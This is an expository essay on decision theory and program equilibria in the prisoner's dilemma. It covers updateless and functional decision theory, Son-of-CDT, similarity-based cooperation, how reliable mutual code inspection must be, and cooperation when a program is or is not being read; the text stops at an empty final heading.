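*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai first set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, starts from a program that knows its own source code, receives a string of memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output string. Instead of taking the input for granted and asking which action is best from there, the program picks the best *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every input it might receive. Functional decision theory does this too. Arbital writes its formula as follows, where *Q* is the agent's procedure, *s* is its input, π is a policy and *U*(*o*) is the value of outcome *o*:

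*Q*(*s*) = [the π that maximizes Σ *U*(*o*) · P(*o*, supposing that *Q* outputs π)](*s*)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and the final (*s*) means that the agent looks up what the best policy prescribes for the input it actually received. A functional theorist therefore doesn't need to make a separate commitment. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, he pays the driver once he is home because "pay when home" is part of the best policy, while an evidential theorist who already knows he is home keeps the money.

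Supporters reply to the causal theorist that they never claimed to influence the copy. They reject the assumption that a rational choice has to rest on a forecast of physical effects. They argue that every way of deciding involves imagining actions one won't take, but that it is odd to imagine one procedure giving two different answers to the same question. Arbital compares this to supposing that 91 is prime on some occasions and composite on others. Someone who supposes that 91 is prime should suppose it throughout. Supporters also deny that Newcomb's predictor is biased against rational people, because it rewards what people choose, however they arrive at the choice, and Rachel could have chosen as Irene did.

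They have a further argument that works less well here. Suppose Bill is a causal theorist who thinks there is an even chance that his copy will cooperate. He expects 1.5 from defecting but gets 0, so his forecast for the action he took was wrong. But once he notices that he is going to defect, he can correct the forecast by concluding that his copy will defect too. He then expects 0 and still defects, because giving his cap to a defector would get him −1.

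The reply is persuasive for exact copies and much less so for anyone else. To apply the formula, Bill has to know what else would be different if his procedure returned a different answer, and Arbital concedes that there is no general method for finding this out. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) lists such "logical counterfactuals" as a promising subject for future research, and *Operationalizing FDT* is one attempt to define them. If Rose grew up in a different family from Bill and was taught to reason by different people, nobody can yet say how much of her decision is an output of his procedure.

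### When these theories recommend defecting

None of these theories implies that Bill should cooperate with everyone. Arbital's example of an opponent he shouldn't cooperate with is a stone with "cooperate" written on it. The stone doesn't model him or resemble him, so his procedure's output changes only his own move, and keeping his cap gets him 3 instead of 2. He should also keep his cap when facing a stone with "defect" written on it, or a stranger whose choice has nothing to do with how Bill thinks. But he should cooperate with FairBot, because it looks for a proof about what his program will do.

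Usually Bill will be unsure which kind of opponent he has. Suppose Rose uses the same procedure as Bill with probability *c*, and otherwise cooperates with some probability *x* that doesn't depend on him. Cooperating gets him 2*c* + (1 − *c*)(3*x* − 1), and defecting gets him (1 − *c*)3*x*. The difference is 3*c* − 1, so he should cooperate if *c* is above one third, whatever *x* is. This agrees with the earlier threshold, because if unrelated opponents toss a coin, a *c* of one third makes the probability of a match two thirds.

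One third is harder to reach than it may sound, because *c* is the probability that the same reasoning produces both decisions, and being equally clever or facing the same payoffs is not enough. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* accepts that people can only guess at each other's reasoning, and so can't cooperate nearly as easily as two programs that know each other's code. Opponents also have a motive to mislead. A comment on *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* warns that if Bill cooperates with everyone who claims to share his decision theory, anyone can make the claim and then defect. Bill would then want evidence about how Rose decides, which brings him closer to relying on inspection again.

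### What a causal decision theorist would turn itself into

Causal theorists see the value of being someone others cooperate with, as long as they can still bring that about. A program that follows causal decision theory would therefore rewrite itself if it could. Supporters of the newer theories call the result *Son-of-CDT*. They generally expect it to reason like a functional theorist about information that others acquire about it after the rewrite, but like a causal theorist about anything others learned earlier.

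Suppose Bill's program can rewrite its own code on 1 June and will play Rose's program on 1 September. Rose's program has a copy of Bill's code, uses it to predict correctly what his program will do, and cooperates if and only if it predicts that his program will cooperate.

*The copy dates from 1 July.* On 1 June it doesn't exist yet, so what Bill's program writes now will affect what Rose's program reads. Writing "cooperate" will lead to a payoff of 2 and writing "defect" to 0, so Bill's program writes "cooperate".

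*The copy dates from 1 May.* Rose's program can predict from the old code how Bill's program will rewrite itself. But by 1 June the copy has already left Bill's machine, so nothing his program writes then can affect the prediction based on it. Defecting gives Bill 1 more than cooperating, however likely Rose's program is to cooperate. Bill's program therefore writes "defect", as Rose's program has predicted, and both players get 0.

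| Bill's program | Payoff if Rose's copy dates from 1 July | If it dates from 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, with no rewrite | 0 | 0 |
| Son-of-CDT | 2 | 0 |
| Functional | 2 | 2 |

The program can write both instructions at once, so that it cooperates with later readers and defects against earlier ones. The rule goes by when the information left Bill's machine, so a copy that left in May still counts as a May copy if Rose first opens it in August. The rule also applies to clones, so two clones that separated in May and each rewrite themselves in June will defect against each other, although they are identical. Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that every later program in the line keeps the original date, and describes that moment as having "magical significance" for them.

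Supporters of the newer theories count this against causal decision theory. They think a good theory of choice shouldn't recommend its own replacement, least of all by something with an arbitrary date built in. Arbital also gives the example of a causal theorist who hires an armed assistant for $100, before the predictor in Newcomb's problem arrives, to stop her taking both boxes. Once the boxes are in front of her, she would pay another $100 to send the assistant away. Defenders of causal decision theory can reply, as Parfit did to Gauthier, that it may be rational to make oneself choose irrationally later.

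Causal and functional decision theorists disagree more about what to call rational than about what to do. In an ordinary program game, Rose's program reads Bill's after he has submitted it, so both theories give him the same reason to submit DupocBot. They differ on cases where the opponent learned about Bill before he could commit, resembles him without reading him, or faces him when he has no way to commit.

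### Programs that see only how alike they are

Philosophers had mostly discussed exact copies, and had asked only informally whether one should also cooperate with opponents who are merely similar. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) turns this question into a game. Each player submits a *policy*, a rule that takes in one number and returns an action. The number measures how different the two policies are, perhaps with some random noise. A trusted mediator might supply it, or it might be inferred from the policies' shared origins. Because the players do commit to a policy, choosing one is an ordinary strategic decision, and the analysis doesn't have to settle the dispute between causal and functional theorists.

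The paper's main example has the same incentives as the caps game. Each policy is a threshold, and it cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold and defects otherwise. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. If both players submit a threshold of 1, the gap is zero and the observed difference never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate and get 2.

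Suppose that Bill tries to gain by lowering his threshold to 0.8.

1. The gap is now 0.2, so both policies observe 0.2 plus noise.
2. His policy cooperates if the total is at most 0.8, which has a probability of 0.6.
3. Rose's cooperates if the total is at most 1, which has a probability of 0.8.
4. His expected payoff is 3 × 0.8 − 0.6, or 1.8, which is less than 2.

Any other reduction in his threshold also lowers his payoff overall. His policy defects more often, but the two policies become less alike, and losing Rose's cooperation lowers his payoff three times as much as withholding his own raises it. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, since it only makes the policies differ. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but so is any other common threshold between 0 and 1. If both players submit 0.5, for example, each cooperates half the time and gets 1. Mutual defection is also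 still possible.

Adding more noise of this kind makes no difference, because the players can adjust their thresholds to match. But if the noise has no upper limit, full cooperation can't be an equilibrium, because only policies that always cooperate would achieve it, and an opponent does better against such policies by always defecting.

The main theorem is a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's. For any outcome that gives both players at least their threat points, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. A single number can thus support every cooperative outcome that full access to the code can. The proof uses a signal that is 0 if both players have submitted the intended policies and 1 otherwise. This works like CliqueBot, except that someone else compares the texts. The signal can be 0 even for two policies that behave quite differently, so the theorem also covers lopsided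 outcomes.

A second theorem rules out unequal payoffs in the best equilibria when the similarity measure behaves more as one would expect. The measure must treat the players symmetrically, rate no opponent as closer to a policy than that policy's own copy, and reveal little about policies that are far apart. Under these conditions, in a symmetric game like the caps game, where each player's action adds a separate amount to each payoff, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. Rose giving her cap every time while Bill gives his only half the time therefore can't be such an equilibrium.

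Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They built a more complicated dilemma, in which each action is a mathematical function and a player can cooperate to any degree. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. They trained two networks in turn, each to maximize its payoff against the other's current policy. In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. This is unsurprising, because a policy that cooperates with similar opponents gains nothing until the opponent has such a policy too.

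The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. All 28 pairs of networks learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to move towards defection as it grew. After the networks trained against each other, 26 of the 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation, and the two players' payoffs differed by only about 0.04 on average.

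Simple learning methods can therefore reach the cooperative equilibria, but only after training that steers the networks towards them. The networks cooperated almost fully at first, then quickly lost some of that cooperation as each adjusted to the other. Practice against random opponents also prepares a network poorly for telling a real cooperator from a skilled defector, so the network may cooperate with policies too unlike its own.

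## How reliable the inspection must be

CliqueBot and DupocBot always receive the opponent's full text, while the similarity-based policies receive only one noisy number. Most real inspection falls somewhere in between, so Bill needs to know how often, and how accurately, two programs must read each other before cooperation can be an equilibrium.

### When a program sometimes fails to read

Suppose each program succeeds in reading the other with probability *q*, independently of whether the other succeeds. A program that fails gets no information about its opponent, but it can detect the failure. Each program therefore needs a *default action* to take when it can't read its opponent.

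The *trusting program* and the *cautious program* both cooperate when they read an exact copy of themselves and defect when they read anything else. When they read nothing, the trusting program cooperates and the cautious program defects.

Suppose first that Bill and Rose both submit the trusting program.

1. Each program either recognises its copy or can't read it. It cooperates in both cases, so each player gets 2.
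2. If Bill submits anything else, Rose's program defects when it reads his, with probability *q*, and cooperates when it fails to, with probability 1 − *q*.
3. Nothing that Bill's new program does will change those chances, so he does best if it always defects. He then expects 3(1 − *q*).
4. He has no reason to switch if 2 is at least 3(1 − *q*), which means that *q* must be at least 1/3.

Now suppose that they both submit the cautious program.

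1. Each program cooperates only when it succeeds in reading the other. Bill therefore gets Rose's cap with probability *q* and gives his own with probability *q*, so he expects 3*q* − *q*, or 2*q*.
2. If he submits anything else, Rose's program either reads an unfamiliar text or reads nothing. It defects in both cases, and he gets at most 0.
3. For every *q* above 0, he therefore does better to stay with the cautious program.

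| | *q* = 0 | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player's payoff from two trusting programs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Most a player can get by switching | 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Are two trusting programs an equilibrium? | No | No | Yes |
| Each player's payoff from two cautious programs | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Most a player can get by switching | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Are two cautious programs an equilibrium? | Yes, but both always defect | Yes | Yes |

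When *q* is 0, only defection is possible, as the theorem on undetectable deviations implies. A small increase in *q* allows a little cooperation, but full cooperation needs a *q* of at least one third. No program could lower that threshold. If two programs always cooperate with each other, each must cooperate when it can't read its opponent, so an opponent who always defects gets at least 3(1 − *q*).

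The figure depends on the payoffs. Full cooperation requires *q* to be at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), which is one half with the dollar prizes Hofstadter offered his friends.

The cautious program does well partly because of the payoffs in the caps game. When only one of two cautious programs succeeds in reading the other, it cooperates while the other defects, so one player gets −1 and the other 3. On average this is still better than mutual defection. If cooperating against a defector gave −5 instead, the expected payoff for each of two cautious programs would be 2*q*² − 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is positive only if *q* is above one half. The threshold for two trusting programs would still be one third, because they never make different moves. The cautious program would therefore require more reliable inspection than the trusting one, unless both readings always succeeded or failed together.

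### When a reading is wrong

Misreading the opponent's program is more dangerous than failing to read it. A program can detect that a reading failed, but after a misreading it may mistake a stranger for a copy of itself, or a copy for a stranger, and act on the mistake without detecting it.

Let *h* be the probability that a program cooperates with its own copy, and *f* the probability that it cooperates with any other program. Two copies get 2*h* each, and a player who switches to "always defect" gets 3*f*. The copies are therefore in equilibrium if 2*h* is at least 3*f*, which means the program must cooperate with copies at least one and a half times as often as with other programs. Gauthier's condition for translucent people sets a similar minimum ratio.

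Suppose a share *e* of successful readings give the wrong result, in either direction. For the cautious program, *h* is *q*(1 − *e*) and *f* is *qe*. The *q* cancels out, so the program works whenever *e* is no more than 0.4, however rarely it succeeds in reading its opponent. For the trusting program, *h* is 1 − *qe* and *f* is 1 − *q* + *qe*, so it works only if *q* is at least 1/(3 − 5*e*).

| Share of readings that mislead | Lowest *q* at which two trusting programs are in equilibrium | Payoff from two cautious programs at *q* = 0.5 |
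|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Above 0.4 | None | Not an equilibrium |

If the cautious program mistakes half of its copies for strangers, the players lose half of their gains, but neither has any reason to switch programs. Mistaking strangers for copies, however, does give them a reason to switch. The calculation also assumes that every unfamiliar text has the same chance of passing for a copy. If Bill can look for the text most likely to fool Rose's program, then *f* is the chance that this text passes, which may be much higher than the average.

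### Bagwell's argument that noise destroys commitment

Programs that misread each other 10 percent of the time can still cooperate, which is surprising given a well-known result in economics. When one firm chooses its output before another, the first often gains by committing to an amount to which the second must adapt. Economists call this the Stackelberg outcome. If the firms choose simultaneously, the result is called the Cournot outcome. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the first firm's advantage disappears if the second observes its choice with even slight noise.

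Huck and Müller (1998) test this with a small game in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. A leader chooses one of two actions, here called left and right. A follower receives a signal about the leader's choice and then makes her own. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader goes left** | 4.8, 2.4 | 1.6, 0.8 |
| **Leader goes right** | 6.4, 3.2 | 3.2, 4.8 |

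The follower always wants to match the leader. If they choose simultaneously, the leader does better by going right whatever the follower does, so both go right and the leader gets 3.2. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, she matches it, so the leader goes left and gets 4.8.

Now suppose that the signal is wrong 1 percent of the time, and look for a pure equilibrium in which the leader goes left.

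1. In such an equilibrium, the follower is certain that the leader has gone left.
2. If her signal indicates right, she therefore concludes that the signal is wrong, and goes left anyway.
3. So she goes left whatever signal she receives.
4. But then the leader gets 6.4 by going right, so going left wasn't an equilibrium choice after all.

In the only pure equilibrium, both go right, just as they would if the follower saw nothing. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the error. If the leader deviated, the follower would receive an accurate signal 99 times out of 100, but she wouldn't believe it.

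In 1997 Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. If the leader occasionally goes right, the follower has a reason to pay attention to her signal. Suppose the signal is wrong 10 percent of the time. In one mixed equilibrium of Huck and Müller's game, the leader goes left with probability 0.9, and the follower goes left whenever her signal indicates left. When it indicates right, the signal is as likely to be correct (0.1 × 0.9) as wrong (0.9 × 0.1), so the follower is indifferent, and she goes left with probability 0.375. The leader then expects 4.6 from either action, so he is indifferent too.

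He loses only 0.2 to the noise. With an error of 1 percent he would get about 4.78, and his payoff approaches the full 4.8 as the error shrinks. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, points out that Bagwell had also noticed this kind of equilibrium. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the reply to games with more players. Unless the payoffs happen to line up in special ways, small noise always leaves an equilibrium close to at least one outcome that rational players could reach without noise. In the duopoly of *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026), the first firm can also keep an advantage under noise, but only if the model meets a further condition.

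The pure equilibrium still exists alongside the mixed one, and the game also has a second mixed equilibrium close to the Cournot outcome. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of equilibrium selection that selects the mixed equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome. To find out which equilibrium people would reach, Huck and Müller put 40 students in each of three groups, with signals that were right always, 99 percent of the time, or 90 percent of the time. Each student played five rounds, each against a different opponent. In the noisy groups, the students drew numbered chips from an urn to decide whether a signal would be accurate.

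| Round | Leaders going left, of 20: no noise | 1 percent error | 10 percent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

With an error of 10 percent, most leaders began as Bagwell's argument suggests, but more went left as they gained experience. With an error of 1 percent, nearly all leaders were going left by the end. The decline in the group without noise looks odd, and Huck and Müller attribute it mainly to boredom with a game that had become too easy.

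The results count against Bagwell's prediction, but I doubt that many students were working out mixed strategies. Going left would also be worthwhile if followers simply believed their signals, and they had little reason to stop believing them. The urn produced only one wrong signal in 100 games in the 1 percent group and five in the 10 percent group.

### Why programs escape the argument

Bagwell's follower can always ignore her signal, and in a pure equilibrium she does. Rose gives up that freedom when she submits a program. Suppose both players submit the cautious program, and that it always gets a reading but 10 percent of its readings are misleading. Even if Rose is quite sure that Bill has submitted a copy, her program has to act on its reading, so it will defect whenever it mistakes his program for a different one.

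If Rose submitted a program that ignored its readings and always defected, Bill's program would recognise hers as a stranger nine times out of ten, and she would get 0.3 instead of 1.8. Because Bill's program reads hers, she has a reason to submit one that responds to its own readings. A leader's commitment to a single action has no such support, because the follower hasn't committed to anything.

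The same difference matters if inspection has a cost. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, the follower observes the leader's action only if she pays a small cost. In many standard games, the equilibrium payoffs are then the same as if she couldn't observe the action at all. A follower who already knows what the leader will do in equilibrium has no reason to pay to observe it, and if she won't observe it, the leader's action can't influence her. Commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational, for instance if they usually choose the better action but sometimes make mistakes.

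Suppose a program's author pays 0.1, perhaps for computer time, when the program reads its opponent's code. Whether two programs can still cooperate depends on how they treat an opponent that doesn't read their code.

- *CliqueBot.* Bill could save 0.1 by submitting "always cooperate" instead. But Rose's CliqueBot would find an unfamiliar text and defect, so he prefers to pay.
- *DupocBot.* Rose's DupocBot can prove that "always cooperate" will cooperate, so it cooperates too. Bill gets 2 instead of 1.9 by switching, so two DupocBots are no longer in equilibrium.
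- *PrudentBot.* This program defects against unconditional cooperators, so Bill can't save the cost without losing Rose's cap.

PrudentBot's rule may seem ungenerous, but it gives other players a reason to keep reading.

### People who think they may give themselves away

People can't submit programs, but they may still worry that others will detect their intentions. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2018) models a player who intends to cooperate and then considers defecting. This player may reveal the change of plan, whereas Gauthier's translucent people reveal a standing disposition.

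Suppose that when Bill or Rose cooperates, that player loses *c* and the other gains *b*. Bill believes that Rose will cooperate with probability *β* if he sticks to his plan, and that if he changes it, she will notice with probability *α* and defect.

1. If he cooperates, he expects *βb* − *c*.
2. If he defects, he gets Rose's cooperation only if she was going to cooperate and doesn't notice the change. He expects (1 − *α*)*βb*.
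3. He should therefore cooperate if *αβb* is at least *c*.

In the caps game, *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, so *αβ* must be at least 1/3. If Bill is certain that Rose would otherwise give her cap, he needs only a one in three chance that she would notice if he decided to defect. The trusting program needs the same reading probability, because there too the opponent cooperates unless she detects a planned defection. If Bill thinks Rose is as likely as not to cooperate, *α* must be at least 2/3. If *β* is below 1/3, he should defect even if Rose is certain to detect it.

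These probabilities are Bill's beliefs, which need not be true. Capraro and Halpern use this to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where nobody can see anyone's face. They suggest that people bring expectations from everyday life, where guilt often shows, though they accept that these are arguably out of place in a laboratory. In a shorter version of the paper, Capraro and Halpern (2016) cite research by Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies, and mention growing evidence that pictures of watching eyes make people give more and litter less.

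The model may well describe what such people are thinking, but it doesn't show that they are right to cooperate. The condition is a good guide only when *α* is close to the real chance of detection.

*β* is also an input to the model rather than something derived within it, and might come, for instance, from Bill's past experience of such games. Mintoff's objection to Gauthier therefore applies here too, since what Rose does may depend on what she expects of Bill.

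### Eight programs with partial information

In the models so far, a program usually receives either a definite answer or no answer. Duclaux and colleagues ran computer experiments in which programs receive graded evidence instead. The experiments use the payoffs of the caps game, and each player chooses among eight programs.

| Program | What it does when it knows its opponent |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates |
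| Always defect | Defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent would do against "always cooperate" |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent would do against "always defect" |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with both "always cooperate" and "always defect" |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent would cooperate with "always defect"; otherwise cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with "always cooperate" or with a program that mirrors it |
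| DupocBot | Cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect |

When every program knows its opponent, three kinds of equilibrium exist: full cooperation, full defection, and a mixture in which both players cooperate in 11 games out of 18. Duclaux and colleagues simulated *replicator dynamics*, in which programs meet at random and a program becomes more common when it earns more than the population average, to find out which kind a population would reach. All 1,000 starting populations ended in full cooperation.

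DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium. In one of them, each player submits it with probability one third and "always cooperate" with probability two thirds. "Always defect" would then get 3 with probability two thirds, for an average of 2, which is what everyone else gets. A smaller share of DupocBots would make defecting the better choice, just as a smaller *q* does against the trusting program.

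Under partial information, a program receives only a belief about its opponent, as in the theorem on undetectable deviations. This belief gives a probability for each of the eight programs. The program adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed *caution level*. For example, with a caution level of 0.8, DupocBot cooperates if the belief gives 70 percent to another DupocBot and 15 percent to TitForTatBot, since it would cooperate with either and the total is therefore at least 0.85.

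The belief centres on the opponent's actual program and spreads to similar ones. A program at distance *d* from the actual one receives a weight proportional to exp(−*d*/*τ*), where *τ* controls how widely the belief spreads. A tiny *τ* puts almost all the weight on the actual program, while a huge *τ* makes all eight programs about equally likely. Duclaux and colleagues measured distance in two ways. The behavioural distance is the number of opponents against which two programs act differently. The syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the code.

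To compare the two, they define *transparency* as the fraction of the initial uncertainty about the opponent that a signal drawn from these beliefs removes on average. If the opponent is equally likely to be any of eight programs, the initial uncertainty is three bits, because identifying the program takes three yes-or-no questions. A transparency of 0.5 leaves one and a half bits, and a transparency of 1 leaves none.

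They then raised transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at several caution levels. At each step they listed all the equilibria and reran the population simulations. The table gives the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

| Caution level | With behavioural distance | With syntactic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
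| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With behavioural distance and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, and every simulated population reaches it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium above this threshold, but no simulated population ends there.

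Below the threshold, nearly every population ends in mutual defection. The exceptions occur in three narrow ranges of low transparency, all with behavioural distance. In those ranges, populations keep cycling among four programs, and both players cooperate in about a fifth of their games.

### How far the thresholds depend on the programs

Some of these results follow from how the programs make decisions. Each program compares a total with a fixed threshold and gives a yes-or-no answer. As transparency rises, its behaviour stays the same until a total crosses the threshold, so any change in the equilibria must be sudden. The experiments provide evidence of where these changes occur, and they show that a single change can take a population from no cooperation to complete cooperation.

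The last row of the table also follows from the design. At any transparency below 1, the belief gives every program some probability, including "always defect". A program with a caution level of 1 therefore can't cooperate unless it would cooperate with all eight programs, which only "always cooperate" would do.

The thresholds come from a single set of eight programs. Duclaux and colleagues tried three other sets, but only with full information. In two of them, every population still reached full cooperation. In the third, which has ten programs, 97.5 percent of populations did. That set includes a program that cooperates with everyone except DupocBot. This helps defectors and hurts DupocBot, so DupocBot recovers very slowly once it is rare.

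Two pairings, DupocBot against DBot and DupocBot against EBot, depend on an unsolved problem in logic. To cooperate in either, DupocBot would have to prove that another proof search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within its length limit. The thresholds in the table assume that the proof doesn't fit. If it does, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, full cooperation also appears in some ranges of low transparency, but not between them.

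A more basic reservation is that the programs don't use all of their information. As long as no other program is at distance zero, the opponent's actual program is the most likely entry in the belief. At any transparency above 0, a program could therefore identify its opponent exactly by finding the largest number. None of the eight does this, because each only compares a total with its caution level. If Bill and Rose could instead submit a program that cooperates when the largest number belongs to a copy of itself and defects otherwise, the two copies would cooperate at a transparency of 0.01, and each would detect any player who switched.

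## What a program should do when it is not being read

The programs discussed so far respond to what they read about the opponent, but not to whether the opponent is reading them. Suppose Bill's program can detect both. He may be tempted to have it cooperate when Rose's program is reading it and defect otherwise. If her program can't read his, nothing his program does can change her move, so giving his cap only leaves him 1 worse off.

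This reasoning takes each case separately, but Bill submits a single program for all of them. When Rose's program reads it, it also reads the instruction for when nobody is reading, and it can defect because of that instruction, which affects what Bill gets.

### Cooperating with and without a reader

Suppose again that each program reads the other with probability *q*, independently. The cautious program cooperates when it reads a copy of itself, whether or not the copy has read it, and defects otherwise. The *opportunistic program* cooperates only when it and a copy of itself have read each other.

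1. Two opportunistic programs cooperate only when both readings succeed, which has a probability of *q*². Each player then gets 2, and otherwise 0, so each expects 2*q*².
2. Two cautious programs earn 2*q* each, as before.
3. Both pairs are equilibria. Each program defects when it reads an unfamiliar text and when it reads nothing, so a player who switches to any other program gets at most 0.

At *q* = 0.5, the cautious programs earn twice as much. The table gives Bill's payoff first.

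| Which programs succeed in reading | Probability | Two cautious programs | Two opportunistic programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Only Bill's | 0.25 | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only Rose's | 0.25 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average | | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The whole difference comes from the cases where only one program can read. When only Bill's can, his cautious program gives a cap and gets none, so he loses 1. When only Rose's can, which happens just as often, her cautious program gives him a cap, and he gains 3. Both players therefore gain on average from these gifts, which two opportunistic programs would not make.

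Now suppose that both players have submitted the cautious program and Bill considers switching to the opportunistic one. The switch would lower his expected payoff from 1 to 0, because Rose's program gives him her cap only when it has read his program, and it would defect on finding the extra condition in the new text. If Rose's program went on treating him as before, his expected payoff would instead rise to 1.25, because he would still get her cap half the time but would give his own only a quarter of the time.

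Switching from the opportunistic program to a cautious one doesn't help either. If Rose has submitted the opportunistic program, Bill's best choice is to submit it too, even though both players would prefer a pair of cautious programs.

The cautious program's advantage depends on *T* + *S* being more than 2*P*, as it is in the caps game. If cooperating against a defector gave −5, two cautious programs would average 0 at *q* = 0.5, while two opportunistic programs would still average 0.5. "Cooperate when read, defect when unread" would then be the better rule for both players.

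### A game with an unread branch

Cooperating can be worthwhile even in a game where neither program can read anything, as long as the programs might have played a different game. *Logical Line-Of-Sight Makes Games Sequential or Loopy* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Each player has a machine and can put in $100, which makes $200 come out of the other player's machine. If both pay, each gains $100. If only one pays, that player loses $100 and the other gains $200. Defecting therefore earns a player $100 more than cooperating, whatever the other does.

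Bill and Rose submit their programs, and chance then decides which of two games they play. With probability *p*, the programs play at the machines and can't read each other. Otherwise, they read each other's code and play the *ultimatum game*. A coin toss makes one of them the proposer, who suggests how to split $1,000. If the other accepts, they split it that way. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

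In this open branch, Rose's program can work out from Bill's code what his program would have done at the machines, although that game never took place. It can agree to an even split if his program would have paid, and insist that he take a smaller share if it wouldn't have.

For example, Rose's program can hold Bill to $300 whichever role it has. As proposer, it offers him $300. As responder, it accepts any offer of $700 or more, and accepts lower offers just rarely enough that Bill does better by offering $700. If Bill's program proposes an even split, Rose's accepts with a probability slightly below 0.6, so he expects slightly less than $300.

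In the essay's main example, a fair coin flip determines the game. If both programs would pay at the machines, each player averages $300. If Bill's program wouldn't pay, he gets $200 at the machines and $300 in the open branch, averaging $250. Rose loses $100 at the machines but gets $700 in the open branch, so she still averages $300.

For other values of *p*, whether Rose can deter Bill depends on how much she can take from him.

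1. By defecting at the machines, Bill gains $100 with probability *p*, so he expects to gain 100*p*.
2. In the open branch, Rose's program can reduce his share from $500 to as little as nothing. This costs him up to 500(1 − *p*).
3. He has no reason to defect if 100*p* is at most 500(1 − *p*), which means that *p* is at most 5/6.

Compensating Rose in full is harder. If Bill defects, she loses $100 at the machines instead of gaining $100, so she is $200 worse off. To make up for this on average, she needs an extra 200*p*/(1 − *p*) in the open branch. She already gets $500 from an even split, so she can gain at most another $500. Full compensation is therefore possible only if *p* is at most 5/7.

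| *p* | Bill's expected gain from defecting | Most that Rose's program can take from him, on average | Rose's expected loss if he defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $50 | $250 | $100 |
| 5/7 | $71 | $143 | $143 |
| 0.8 | $80 | $100 | $160 |
| 5/6 | $83 | $83 | $167 |
| 0.9 | $90 | $50 | $180 |

StrivingForLegibility also arrives at 5/6, but by treating deterrence and compensation as the same thing. The essay gives the formula 200*p*/(1 − *p*) for the compensation Rose needs, which reaches $1,000, the most she can demand, when *p* is 5/6. But $500 of that $1,000 was already hers. 5/6 is still the right limit for deterrence, because Bill gains only half of what Rose loses and can lose only half of the $1,000, and these two differences cancel out. When *p* is between 5/7 and 5/6, Rose's program can make defection a bad choice for Bill, but it can't fully compensate her if he defects anyway.

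Even full compensation holds only on average. If chance selects the machines, Rose's program pays $100 without any information about what Bill's will do, and if his doesn't pay, she never gets the money back. The essay's calculation assumes that winning $100 matters as much as losing $100.

At the machines, Bill's program has the information that nobody will read it. If it reconsidered then, it would keep the $100, but in the open branch Rose's program would detect from its code that it reconsiders. To get the even split, it has to follow the policy that was best before chance selected a game, as in updateless reasoning. Bill can submit such a program without accepting any particular decision theory, because he chooses it before the draw and it gives him the highest expected payoff.

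Mutual defection at the machines can also be an equilibrium. If both programs split the $1,000 evenly regardless of what the other would have done at the machines, each player does best to submit a program that doesn't pay.

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (abramdemski, 2018) contains an earlier and looser version of the idea. A player who predicts an opponent by working through simpler versions of the same game can treat those versions as earlier rounds, and so play tit for tat in a single-round dilemma. abramdemski calls this an informal aid to intuition, warns readers not to take it too seriously, and notes that repeated games have many bad equilibria as well as good ones. The two-branch game is easier to assess because it specifies who can read what and how much a reader can withhold.

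### When unread defection is the best choice

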